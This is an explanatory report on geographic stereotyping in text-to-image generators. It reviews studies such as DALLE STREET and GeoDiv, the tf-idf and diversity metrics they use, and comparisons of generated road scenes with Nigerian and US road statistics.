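# Geographic stereotyping in text-to-image generators: country-level colours, objects, clothing and people counts compared with population data

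## What happens when a prompt names a country

An image generator, or text-to-image system, is software that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. A country prompt names a country or nationality, as in "a house in Nigeria". This example leaves nearly everything else open, including the colour of the walls, the state of the road, and whether anyone stands outside and in what clothes. The generator has to fill in these details to make a picture, and it tends to do so differently for different countries. Geographic stereotyping occurs when the added details exaggerate common ideas about a country.

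### Learning from captioned images

A generator learns from pairs of images and captions, mostly gathered from the web. LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, holds 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). Betker, Goh and colleagues report in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that people who write web captions usually leave out background objects and the number, colours and sizes of things in a scene. Those are largely the features this report examines. If a caption reads only "street in Lagos", training associates the name with everything in the photograph, including the paint, the cars and the crowd, and nothing in the caption distinguishes what is typical of Lagos from what happened to be there that afternoon. Over many pairs, whatever recurs in images captioned with a country's name becomes likely in pictures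 generated for that country. If people use the country's name in captions for festivals more often than for bus queues, the generated pictures are more likely to show festivals.

Some developers now replace most web captions with generated ones. Betker and colleagues, who built DALL·E 3 at OpenAI, trained a separate model to write long descriptions and used its output for 95% of the training captions. These descriptions include colours and objects that web captions leave out, but the generator also learns any recurring patterns in the captioning model's descriptions.

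Most of the generators in the older studies are diffusion models. According to IEEE's *Diffusion models*, developers train them by gradually adding random noise to real images until nothing recognisable is left, and fitting a neural network to reverse one step of that process. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the prompt guiding each step. According to *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023), Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to convert the prompt into a list of numbers, a second network to combine those numbers with the noisy image and predict a cleaner one, and a decoder to turn the result into pixels. The word "Nigeria" therefore affects the whole image, including the sky and background.

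The generator normally produces a new picture, not a copy of a stored one. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) reports work by the physicists Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, who traced the novelty to the way diffusion models assemble an image patch by patch. Newer systems may not use diffusion. The image generator built into OpenAI's GPT-4o is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025), which means it produces the picture as a sequence in which each piece depends on the pieces before it.

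### Why one picture is not enough

The starting noise comes from a number called the seed. With the same seed and the same prompt, Stable Diffusion returns the same image every time. Public interfaces usually pick a new seed for each request, so a user who types "a house in Nigeria" twice gets two different houses.

An association between a country and a feature is a probability, so it cannot be estimated from a single image. Suppose a generator is given a prompt naming country A, and six of ten images show a certain garment. The true rate for that prompt could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30% to about 80%. If 60 of 100 images show the garment, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. These ranges account only for random variation between seeds. A different wording ("a person from A", "people at a market in A") may have a different rate.

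Country-level aggregation pools the features of many images into one figure or distribution per country, and datasets such as DALLE STREET are designed to allow this. Because inspecting thousands of images by hand is tedious, researchers often pass them to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can list objects, count people or answer questions about a scene. The material items it lists, such as garments, dishes and building types, are called artifacts.

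### Prompt revision

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an image generator, describes this step, called prompt revision, as widely adopted.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4 rewrote vague requests into more detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, "filling in interesting details", according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI's *Image generation*, the developer documentation for its later GPT Image models, gives a harmless example. The request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute, in a heartwarming style, which the user had not asked for. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* includes a sample response with two images from one request, each made from a different rewritten prompt.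 This is harder for researchers to deal with because both the rewriting and the image noise introduce random variation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that a newer system can also search the web in "thinking mode" before producing a final image.

For country prompts this matters a good deal. If the language model expands "a house in Nigeria" into a paragraph that mentions red earth and a tin roof, the image model is only following orders, and the association lies in the text. The system card for DALL·E 3 includes a telling pair of pictures of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park. The two prompts differ by the single word "Japanese". The word changed the man's apparent ethnicity and also the blurred scene behind him. (It is one pair, so some of the difference may be luck.)

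Companies can also use prompt revision to increase diversity. Early test images of people from DALL·E 3 mostly showed young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to specify more varied people. The company acknowledged that the resulting mix may not match the population of any particular place. Adobe's Firefly also seemed to rewrite prompts for diversity, and AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* found that it adapted flags and backgrounds to the user's country. Researchers in Madrid and Berlin could therefore get different images of a presidential candidate from the same prompt. To tell whether an association comes from the image model, researchers have to record the revised prompt or switch revision off, as some experiments do.

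### Three claims about the same garment

The garment discussed earlier appears in 60% of the images for country A, a share written as $p_A$. This share can support three different claims, each of which needs data that the previous one did not.

The weakest claim is that images for country A differ from images for country B. To check it, the researcher generates a similar batch with the same generator and prompt, changing only the country's name, and measures the garment's frequency there, $p_B$. If the garment appears in 5% of those images, the claim holds. This calculation uses no data about either real country. The researcher can also compare A's images with those from a default prompt, which is the same request with no place named. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison by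 continent with household objects. For 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens, the image from the default prompt was closer to the North American images than to those for any other continent tested. A common statistic called tf-idf, which is high when an item is frequent for one country and rare for the others, also supports only this weakest claim when it is calculated on generated images alone. It identifies what distinguishes A's images from those of the other countries in the batch, but it doesn't measure whether they resemble the real country.

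The second claim is that images for A differ from the real A. Testing it requires a real-world baseline, $r_A$, which is the share of people in A who wear the garment in the kind of situation the images show. If $r_A$ is also 60%, the generator is accurate on this point, however much the images for A and B differ. If $r_A$ is 20%, the images overstate how common the garment is. This claim can be true even when the first is false. A generator that put 60% of people in jeans for every country would show no difference between A and B, but it would still be wrong about any country where few people wear them.

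Good baselines are hard to find because censuses count people and households, not clothing such as headscarves. Photographs can be used instead, but they reflect what people chose to photograph, and a collection of tourist pictures has its own skew. The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Bianchi and colleagues found that their automatic measure classified 99% of generated "software developers" as white, compared with 56% of software developers in American labour statistics. They used American figures because the training data had been compiled in the United States, and a comparison with software developers worldwide would give a different gap.

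The third claim, that images for A exaggerate a trait commonly attributed to A, is what most people have in mind when they call a picture stereotyped. It requires $p_A$ to exceed $r_A$, and it requires evidence that people attribute the garment to A, such as a survey or an existing list of stereotypes. A researcher who decides which garments look stereotypical without such evidence has assumed part of the answer. If the images for A also contain far too many umbrellas, but nobody associates A with umbrellas, that is a bias, meaning any skew from a chosen baseline, but not a stereotype. If 85% of people in A wear the famous garment, a generator that shows it on 60% of the people it depicts under-represents it, even though a foreign viewer may find the pictures stereotyped.

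An alignment score, an automatic rating of how well an image matches its prompt, doesn't show whether the image stereotypes the country, and it may even be higher when the image does. *Culture in Action* (2025), an evaluation of six generators on pictures of social activities, includes a case where a widely used score was higher for the culturally wrong image because of exaggerated extras such as elephants.

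### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Much of this research aims to study culture, which is hard to measure directly. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that researchers usually measure a proxy instead. Country is a convenient proxy because a prompt can name it in a word, researchers can recruit judges by it, and statistical offices publish figures by it. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests whether generated images meet cultural expectations, uses countries to approximate cultural groups for similar reasons, but warns that this may conflate culture with nationality. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats the country as an "operational proxy" and notes that no country corresponds to a single unified culture.

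Country averages don't show how a trait varies within a country. A garment worn by 60% of a population might be universal in one region and unknown in the next, or it might be spread evenly across the country. A generator could reach the same 60% by dressing everyone as members of the largest ethnic group. The average is identical in all these cases. It also doesn't separately represent a people whose territory crosses a border, and it hides the difference between a capital and a village, which for houses and clothes may well be larger than the difference between two neighbouring countries. The wording of a prompt can add to the confusion. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" because the second phrase can be read as an ethnicity.

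### Two episodes from 2023

Geographic stereotyping in image generators reached a wide public after BuzzFeed published Midjourney pictures of what Barbie would look like in 194 countries on 7 July 2023 (Koh, *A list of AI-generated Barbies from 'every country' gets blasted on Twitter*). The South Sudanese Barbie carried a gun, the German one wore military-style clothes, and the Thai one was blonde. People from the Middle East were among the critics, and Middle East Eye's *Barbie* quotes complaints that the dolls were "white-washed". The article carried a disclaimer that the images "reveal biases and stereotypes that currently exist within AI models", as quoted in My Imperfect Life's *People are not happy about these AI Barbies from 'every country'*. BuzzFeed later took the article down.

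The list was weak evidence because it included only one picture per country. Readers could not tell whether Midjourney gave the South Sudanese doll a gun nearly every time or once in fifty tries. The complaints also described different problems. Blonde hair on a Thai doll doesn't match the real population but hardly follows a common idea about Thais, while the gun may reflect a stereotype.

Later the same year, Ghosh and Caliskan studied batches of images, which the Barbie list lacked. They used 136 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1: "a front-facing photo of a person", three versions of it by gender, 24 that named one of six continents, and 108 that named one of 27 countries, mostly the most populous on each continent. They made 50 images per prompt, let the seed vary as it would for an ordinary user, and did not repeat any of the runs. To compare two prompts, they converted each image into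 a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and averaged the similarity over all 2,500 pairs of images, one from each prompt. A score near 1 means the images are very alike, and a score near 0 means they are unlike.

The default "person" most resembled a person from Europe (0.71) or North America (0.68), and was much less similar to a person from Africa or Asia (both a little above 0.4). Among countries, the United States scored highest (0.77) and Papua New Guinea lowest (0.31). The generator's "person from Oceania" resembled its Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) but hardly resembled its Papua New Guineans (0.31). The two researchers also inspected the images and found that the default faces were light-skinned. Variance within a batch was 0.1 or more for countries such as the United States, Britain and Germany, but below 0.01 for Egypt, Bangladesh,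 Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, whose images were much more uniform.

Ghosh and Caliskan had not set out to study sexualised content, but the generator's safety filter kept blacking out images of women from Latin America, so they ran a separate detector for it over the batches. Images for "woman from Venezuela" averaged 0.77 on the detector's scale, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.13 for Japan.

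Nearly all of these claims compare generated images with other generated images. The main exception is a rough comparison with population data. The researchers point out that light-skinned Western men make up less than a quarter of humanity, so a default that looks like them cannot match the world's population. CLIP, the model used to measure similarity, also has documented biases. If it is poor at telling apart faces from rarely photographed countries, it would score those batches as more uniform than they are. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion itself relies on CLIP, which explains how the bias might get into the images but does not make CLIP an unbiased measure of them. Their hand ratings of similarity are better support because they agreed closely with the CLIP scores. Neither the scores nor the ratings can separate the parts of an image. A low similarity between "person"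 and "person from Ethiopia" may come from skin, clothing, background or all of them together, and telling these apart requires listing what is in the images.

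## How one study built a profile of each country from generated images

In *Crossroads of Continents*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2024) listed the contents of nearly 10,000 generated pictures of scenes in 67 countries, measured their colours and counted the people in them. The researchers, at George Mason University, mainly wanted to test vision-language models' knowledge of different cultures. They needed labelled pictures from many countries, so they made their own set, DALLE STREET, with DALL·E 3. They presented the work at WACV, a computer-vision conference, in February 2025.

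### The images and the prompt

The name refers to Dollar Street, a collection of real photographs of household objects and scenes. Professional and volunteer photographers took them in 63 countries, with an emphasis on poor and remote places. Dollar Street has about 200 categories, and Mukherjee and colleagues kept ten that all their annotators considered relevant to culture: cars, drinking vessels, family snapshots, front doors, homes, kitchens, plates of food, social drinks, wall decorations and wardrobes. This selection probably excluded categories that look much the same everywhere, so it favours differences between countries. The researchers used the same 63 countries and added Bulgaria, Greece, Latvia and Lithuania as new annotators joined the project.

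The researchers planned 10 images in each of DALL·E 3's two styles, "vivid" and "natural", for every combination of country and category, or 13,400 in all. OpenAI's content filters and a limited budget (the images cost about $800) reduced this to 9,935, or about 148 per country. The images are spread fairly evenly across countries, with 139 for South Africa and 160 for Haiti, for example. But each combination of country and category has only about 15 images. If a hat appears in 9 of 15 family snapshots, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 80%.

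Every image came from the same template: "A typical scene of {category} in {country}, culturally accurate and detailed." This wording limits what the results show about ordinary use. "Typical" can mean either what a visitor would see most often or what best distinguishes the place, and "culturally accurate" is a request to make the culture visible. Most Dutch kitchens contain an ordinary refrigerator, but someone asked to draw a culturally accurate Dutch kitchen has a reason to add blue tiles and a vase of tulips. The "vivid" style, which produces dramatic, hyper-real pictures, may also encourage such additions.

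DALLE STREET shows what DALL·E 3 draws when the prompt asks for something typical of a country. A plain prompt such as "a kitchen in Peru" may produce fewer ponchos. The study did not test plain prompts, so it cannot show how much asking for typical images changed the results. It also did not use prompts that name no country, so it can compare each country only with the other 66. DALL·E 3 normally has a language model rewrite the prompt first, and this rewriting may have added some of the cultural detail.

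*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used a plainer prompt, "photo of a {entity} in {country}", with 250 images for each pair of object and country. Cars in India still came out old and dilapidated, although real photographs of Indian cars showed a wide range. So images can be skewed even without the word "typical" in the prompt, but nobody has measured how much the word adds to the skew.

### From a picture to a list of objects

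Mukherjee and colleagues gave each image to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts pictures, and asked for a structured list of everything in the foreground and background, divided into objects relevant to the category and other objects. The list had to include each object's colour, number (exact below ten, otherwise "more than 10") and other attributes. They asked for the architectural style of buildings, the clothing and headgear of people, the exact type of food with a short recipe, and the subject of any painting on the wall. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from text, then turned the result into a simple list such as "red apple, blue car, green tree".

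This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the instructions told the model to be as specific as possible, so it had to name an exact dish rather than answer "stew". If the picture is ambiguous, the model has to guess, and its guess may follow the same associations the study is trying to measure. Second, the output was limited to 300 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 English words, which leaves little room for plain background objects after the clothing and the recipe.

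The other weakness is that the instructions for GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the final list, named the country. GPT-4V received only the picture. If the instructions mentioned a plate of food in Ethiopia, for example, GPT-4 Turbo could turn "flatbread" into "injera" without further evidence from the image. A simple check would be to repeat this step without the country's name and see whether the national items become less common.

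### Scoring the items with tf-idf

Most items on these lists, such as tables and windows, are of little interest because they appear for every country. To find the distinctive ones, Mukherjee and colleagues used tf-idf. In its standard form, the score of artifact $a$ for country $c$ is

$$\text{score}(a,c)=\text{tf}(a,c)\times\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(a)}$$

where $\text{tf}(a,c)$ is how often the artifact appears for that country, $N$ is the number of countries, and $\text{df}(a)$ is the number of countries for which it appears at all. Here is the calculation for four items in images of Greece, with invented counts and $N=67$:

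| Item | Images of Greece with the item | Countries with the item | $\ln(67/\text{df})$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 70 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| olive branch | 12 | 10 | 1.90 | 22.8 |
| moussaka | 8 | 2 | 3.51 | 28.1 |
| toga | 1 | 1 | 4.20 | 4.2 |

Tables score zero because they appear for every country. Moussaka scores higher than the olive branch, although fewer images contain it, because it appears for only one other country. The toga appears in only one of about 148 images but still scores higher than tables, which appear in 70. An item can therefore score high because it is common for one country or merely because it is rare for the others.

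How far this problem affects DALLE STREET depends on the exact formula, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe only in words. They multiplied an artifact's frequency for a country by the inverse of "the number of times an artifact occurs across all countries". Taken literally, this could never give a score above 1, since an item cannot occur more often for one country than for all countries together. But the average score in the study was about 1.7, so the actual calculation must include a logarithm or some other scaling. The published results list items and scores but not the share of images with each item ($p_A$), which any comparison with the real country would need. For example, a toga is among the items listed for Greece, but readers cannot tell whether it appeared in one image or fifty. The researchers released the images and code, so others could calculate the share.

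The method also depends on how the software matches names. The examples include "chullos" for Bolivia and "chullo" for Peru, the plural and singular names for the same Andean hat. If the software treated them as different items, each would look unique to one country and score too high.

The scoring follows *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) but omits an important restriction to known stereotypes. *ViSAGe* started from SeeGULL, an existing collection of stereotypes about nationalities, and calculated tf-idf scores only for the 385 attributes that annotators agreed a picture could show. A high score therefore meant that a known stereotype was distinctive of a group's images. Mukherjee and colleagues scored everything and described the high-scoring items as most likely stereotypical. Their scores show that an item is distinctive of a country's images, but not that people associate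 it with the country. Few readers would need a survey to accept that people associate berets with France, but a survey would help for zinnias in Bolivia, another of the study's examples.

### Eighteen thousand entries

The study reports more than 18,000 unique artifacts. The exact figure, 18,212, is the sum of the lists for the 67 countries, so an item that appears for several countries counts once for each. The llama, an example for both Bolivia and Peru, counts at least twice. A red apple and a green apple also count as two artifacts. Without adjectives, the total falls to 10,035, or about 150 names per country. This total still includes repeats across countries, so the number of different artifacts must be lower. In principle, it could be as low as 181, the length of the longest list (the United Kingdom's).

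The lists are of similar length, from 244 entries with adjectives for Lebanon and Russia to 312 for Indonesia. Papua New Guinea has 279 and the United States 273. Ghosh and Caliskan had found Stable Diffusion's pictures of people from Papua New Guinea far more uniform than its pictures of Americans, and these counts show no similar gap. They are a rough measure of variety, though, because an item that appears in one image adds as much to the count as an item that appears in a hundred. Household scenes may also vary even if faces don't.

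Mukherjee and colleagues marked 4,019 entries, or 22%, as outliers because their scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean (above 3.01 or below 0.47). In the appendix, they describe all of these as strongly associated with a country. But a low tf-idf score normally means that the item is common to many countries or hardly appears for this one. Only the entries above 3.01 can be distinctive, and the researchers do not report how many there are. The threshold is also lenient. About 32% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, so 22% is not evidence of unusually many strong associations. The researchers acknowledge that someone still has to remove ordinary items such as tables and mailboxes by hand.

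Many of the examples are familiar national symbols. Austria has the dirndl, lederhosen and pretzels; Canada has poutine, moose and snowmobiles; Vietnam has the ao dai, pho and conical hats. Others are less expected, such as Bulgaria's moussaka, terracotta and spanakopita, a spinach pastry best known as a Greek dish. The lists alone don't show whether DALL·E 3 drew food from neighbouring Greece or whether GPT-4V or GPT-4 Turbo mistook a Bulgarian pastry for spanakopita.

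The examples table also has entries for Germany (Oktoberfest, bratwurst, dirndl), Japan (kimono, sushi, tatami) and Morocco (tagine, kaftan, mint tea). None of these countries is among the 67 or in the two collections of real photographs that the study used, so these nine entries cannot come from the DALLE STREET images. The table reappears with the same three countries in Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2025), *Supplementary Material*, the appendix to the conference version. A note above it says only that the associations come from model generations and may not always be accurate.

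A language model most likely wrote or extended the table from general knowledge. Some entries for countries that are in the dataset also suggest this. Togo's include the Yam Festival and the Agbadza dance, and Thanksgiving is listed for the United States. A wall painting might show a dance, but it is hard to see how software could identify a particular harvest festival in a picture of a wardrobe. The table is best read as an illustration, and an item in it counts as a finding only if the images support it.

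### What the annotators checked

To check whether GPT-4V had invented any of the artifacts it listed, three people each reviewed 100 samples. For each sample, they saw the image with its country and category, ticked the listed artifacts they could find, and marked which of those were culturally relevant. They mostly agreed on relevance and considered more than half of the artifacts relevant.

The first figure is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. Every option came from the list that GPT-4V had made for that image, with no false items mixed in, so an annotator who ticked everything would have given a perfect result. Mukherjee and colleagues also dropped cases in which an annotator had marked fewer than two artifacts as present, because people who were unsure might pick one anyway. This may have removed the cases where GPT-4V did worst. The test also did not count objects that GPT-4V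 missed. Jha and colleagues had used a stricter design, in which annotators saw each group's known stereotypes mixed with an equal number of unrelated attributes. They were on average three times as likely to select a stereotype as an unrelated attribute, a difference that careless ticking could not produce.

In a separate check of whole images, fourteen people each rated about 300 images on a five-point scale, indicating how much they agreed that each was "one of the possible (stereo)typical" representations of the category for the country. Most agreed or strongly agreed. People who were unsure tended to choose the middle of the scale, and only 2 of 304 images drew disagreement.

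Annotators judged whether an image was a possible stereotypical representation of a country, not whether it was accurate. An annotator should therefore agree that a picture of a French family in berets around a heap of baguettes represents France, however few French families look like that. A dataset full of caricatures could still get high agreement. The researchers took high agreement as evidence that the images represent countries effectively, and a recognisable caricature may be good enough for their purpose, which was to build a test of cultural recognition.

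The annotators also had limited knowledge of the countries. All 14 lived in the United States and were between 25 and 40 years old. The researchers recruited them from university computer science labs and through social contacts. They had varied backgrounds, but 14 people can hardly know daily life in 67 countries. Before rating the images, they guessed where each one was set, and on average they named the right country for only 19%. Their notes on which details identified a country are also uneven. The notes include baguette, cheese and wine for France, a sombrero for Pakistan, and "black people" for Ghana, Haiti, Malawi and four other countries.

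### Guessing where a picture comes from

If generated images carry stronger national markers than real life does, it should be easier to tell where they are set. Mukherjee and colleagues asked two vision-language models, GPT-4V and the openly available LLaVA-NeXT, to name the region shown in each image. Because the models often refused to name a country, the study used the 19 United Nations sub-regions that cover its countries, such as Eastern Africa or Southern Europe. The researchers ran the same test on Dollar Street and on MaRVL, a collection of web images that native speakers of five languages selected.

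| Images | GPT-4V correct | LLaVA correct |
|---|---|---|
| DALLE STREET (generated) | 56% | 78% |
| Dollar Street (photographs) | 36% | 37% |
| MaRVL (web images) | 42% | 19% |

GPT-4V did 20 percentage points better on the generated images than on the Dollar Street photographs, and LLaVA did 41 points better. The real gap for GPT-4V may be larger, since it often declined to answer for policy reasons and each refusal counted as an error. The two Street collections have the same ten categories and nearly the same countries, so the result fits the idea that DALL·E 3 includes more clues to location than ordinary homes contain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may do so well because it relies more on stereotypical associations, which the generated images supply.

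There are other explanations. The prompt asked for a typical, culturally accurate scene, while Dollar Street's photographers recorded what individual families owned. A photograph that shows little besides a cup gives little clue to where it was taken, while a generated scene is likely to include the whole room around the cup. The regional mix also differs. Southern and South-eastern Asia supply 34% of the Dollar Street photographs but only 16% of the generated images, so a model that is weak on those regions will lose more points on Dollar Street. Comparing scores region by region would remove the effect of the regional mix, but not of the other differences.

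On a subset of the generated images, the 14 annotators chose the right sub-region 43% of the time, even though they could give up to five answers per image. People would probably do better if the images were full of obvious national clichés. Many of the markers may belong to a whole region, such as clothing that looks West African but not specifically Togolese, or they may be patterns that a model detects and people overlook. No one tested the annotators on real photographs, so it isn't known whether generated images are easier for people to place.

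A marker can also make a country recognisable without exaggerating anything. Street signs in the correct script, for example, would make generated images both easier to place and more accurate. Conversely, an accurate picture can be hard to place if it doesn't match what the recogniser associates with the country. GPT-4V was better at placing Dollar Street photographs of poorer families in Africa and Asia, and of richer families in the Americas. If DALL·E 3 tends to draw African homes as poor, GPT-4V will place them correctly more often, whether or not the poverty is realistic.

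The recognition scores are decent evidence that DALLE STREET contains stronger regional cues than Dollar Street, under a prompt that asked for them, but weak evidence of exaggeration. Testing for exaggeration would require counting particular markers in both collections, such as the share of kitchens with a patterned rug.

### Newer generators

No published study appears to have repeated the DALLE STREET procedure on a newer generator. OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in 2023 and has since moved to image models of a different design, so the artifact lists may not describe current systems. Two later studies examine some of the same questions with other methods.

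Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, used tf-idf to study DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without a place and then for 31 combinations of language and place. None of the prompts asked for a typical example. They mainly studied the text of the revised prompts, but they also applied tf-idf to a vision-language model's descriptions of the images. The software first reduced words to their dictionary form, which would merge "chullo" and "chullos".

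They also added a measure that deals with the toga problem. For each place, they took the ten terms with the highest tf-idf scores and calculated the share of the 280 prompts to which the system had added at least one of them. If the terms appeared in only 5 prompts, they would be curiosities, but if they appeared in 250, the system would be adding the same few ideas to housing, transport and politics alike. Urman and colleagues found that the system added a narrower vocabulary to prompts about non-Western places, and that prompts about the United States stayed closest to those with no place named. This share can't be calculated from Mukherjee and colleagues' published scores, but it could be from their images.

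*Culture in Action* supplies the comparison with real photographs that the artifact lists lack. It covers 16 countries and six generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with prompts for social activities such as weddings and greetings. A language model first proposes stereotypical features $d$ for each country. Software then gives every generated image $I_n$ an alignment score $f(I_n,d)$ for each feature and subtracts the average score of real photographs, $\bar f_{\text{real}}(d)$. The exaggeration score is the largest positive difference, averaged over the $N$ images:

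$$\text{exaggeration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{d}\,\max\bigl(0,\;f(I_n,d)-\bar f_{\text{real}}(d)\bigr)$$

Suppose real photographs of an Indonesian game average 0.20 for "elephant" and a generated image scores 0.27. If no other feature shows a larger gap, the image's exaggeration is 0.07.

This is closer to a test of stereotyping than anything in DALLE STREET, but the score is hard to interpret on its own. Individual photographs vary around their average, and the formula keeps only the largest positive difference, so even an ordinary photograph would usually score above zero. A fairer baseline than zero would be the score of real photographs left out of the average. The researchers collected 20 photographs per prompt from Google searches and kept the five with the highest CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt. In their own results, CLIPScore rose with exaggeration,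 so the filter may favour stereotypical photographs. If it does, the average for real photographs is too high and the method underestimates how much the generators exaggerate.

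## Houses, roads and signs of wealth compared with real photographs

Unlike the artifact lists from DALLE STREET, *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of images that contain each item, for roads, buildings and household objects. Its prompts took the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria", with no request for anything typical. They covered 16 countries and ten everyday things: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. Four openly available generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs) each made 250 images for every pair of object and country, or 160,000 in all. With 250 images, random variation moves a share such as 77% by about five percentage points either way.

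### The same questions for every image

Five language models generated questions about each object, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof, and another merged their lists. Google's Gemini generated a fixed set of questions about backgrounds. For each image, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first checked that the feature was visible, then chose one or more answers from a set list. It chose "none of the above" for 2.6% of the image-question pairs.

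To test the model's answers, Basu and colleagues had three people answer each of 240 image-question pairs. The model's answer matched the majority answer for 86% of the pairs. This is good enough to trust a large difference between countries, but not a difference of a few points.

A fixed list of answers makes countries comparable but can obscure what the images show. The choices for a house's main material were concrete, stone, metal, wood, glass and brick, but not plaster or mud brick. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were classified as stone and 88% of British houses as brick. The Egyptian figure indicates that the houses look very similar, but some of the "stone" may be sand-coloured plaster.

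### What the diversity score measures

Basu and colleagues summarised the answers to each question in a diversity score. If a share $p_i$ of the images has answer $i$, and there are $K$ possible answers, the score is

$$D=\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when every image has the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the effective number of answers. The rest of the formula rescales this number to run from 0 to 1, so that scores can be compared across questions with different numbers of answers.

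The background question about roads has four answers. Here are three invented distributions:

| Paved | Dirt or gravel | Natural ground | Tiled or courtyard | $e^H$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 1.80 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the entropy is $-(0.85\ln 0.85+3\times 0.05\ln 0.05)\approx 0.59$, so there are effectively 1.8 answers, and the score is $0.80/3\approx 0.27$. The third row describes the opposite kind of country but has the same score.

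The score therefore measures variety, not accuracy. If 85% of a country's cars really are on paved roads, an accurate generator scores 0.27, and a generator that scores 1 is badly wrong. The wealth ratings have the same problem, because Basu and colleagues deliberately treated an even spread as ideal. An even spread over five levels would make a fifth of every country's scenes destitute and another fifth luxurious, which probably matches no real country.

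The individual shares are more informative than the averages. Egypt had the highest average score of the 16 countries across all questions and generators (0.41), even though it is the country with the near-identical stone houses. India had the lowest (0.34). Basu and colleagues also report that richer countries tended to score slightly lower, but the correlation with national income was only about −0.28, which could easily be chance with 16 countries.

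### Dirt roads in Nigeria and paved roads in the United States

Averaged over the four generators, 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. This looks like a clear stereotype, and it is one of the few results that official statistics can help to check.

Nigeria's Infrastructure Concession Regulatory Commission estimated in 2017 that about 60,000 of the country's 195,000 km of road were paved, which leaves 69% unpaved. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that 82% were unpaved. In the United States, 4.68 million of 6.64 million km were paved in 2019, leaving 30% unpaved, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Public Road Length*.

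| | Nigeria, unpaved | United States, paved |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images of cars | 77% | 85% |
| Official or press figures for road length | 69–82% | 70% |

By this comparison, the generators portray Nigeria about accurately and the United States too favourably. But the images show cars while the statistics measure road length, so a long farm track with two cars a day adds more to the statistics than a short, crowded street in Lagos.

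The result is very different when roads are weighted by traffic. Ochonma, also in BusinessDay, reports that federal roads make up 18% of Nigeria's network but carry about 70% of its traffic. Only 3% of the federal network is unpaved, according to the newspaper's other report. If traffic is spread evenly over the federal roads, at least $0.70\times 0.97\approx 68\%$ of Nigerian traffic runs on paved roads, and at most 32% on unpaved ones. By this measure, the generators show dirt roads more than twice as often as they should.

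American roads have a similar imbalance. State highway agencies have paved more than 99% of the rural mileage they run, from interstates to major collector roads, according to the 2024 edition of the Federal Highway Administration's *Public Road Length* (2025). The 30% of American roads that are unpaved must therefore be mostly smaller roads with less traffic. If so, paved roads carry well over 70% of American traffic, and 85% may not be an exaggeration.

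Traffic isn't a perfect baseline either. Photographed cars are often parked, and many Nigerian cars park on local roads, most of which are unpaved. The Nigerian figures are also rough, and the commission says many paved roads are in very poor condition, so a vision-language model could misclassify broken tarmac as dirt. Still, the 77% matches reality only if cars are spread evenly across the road network, which they are not.

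Street photographs are closer to the right unit of comparison. *Paved or unpaved?* (2024) classified road surfaces in 105 million pictures from Mapillary, where volunteers upload street views. Nearly all urban roads were paved, while rural roads varied more. A generator that places most Nigerian cars in the countryside would therefore show too many dirt roads even if it depicted villages accurately.

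But street-view collections also have gaps. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) found uneven coverage in 28 cities, even where the photographs were dense, and traced some of the unevenness to features such as city layout.

Other shares from *GeoDiv* are harder to check. Dense buildings appeared in the background of 57% of the images for India but only 17% of those for the United Arab Emirates. Population density wouldn't show whether these shares are accurate, because it measures people per square kilometre, not buildings in view. A census of wall materials would help check the share of stone houses, but it would count a block of forty flats as forty dwellings, whereas a picture would show one building.

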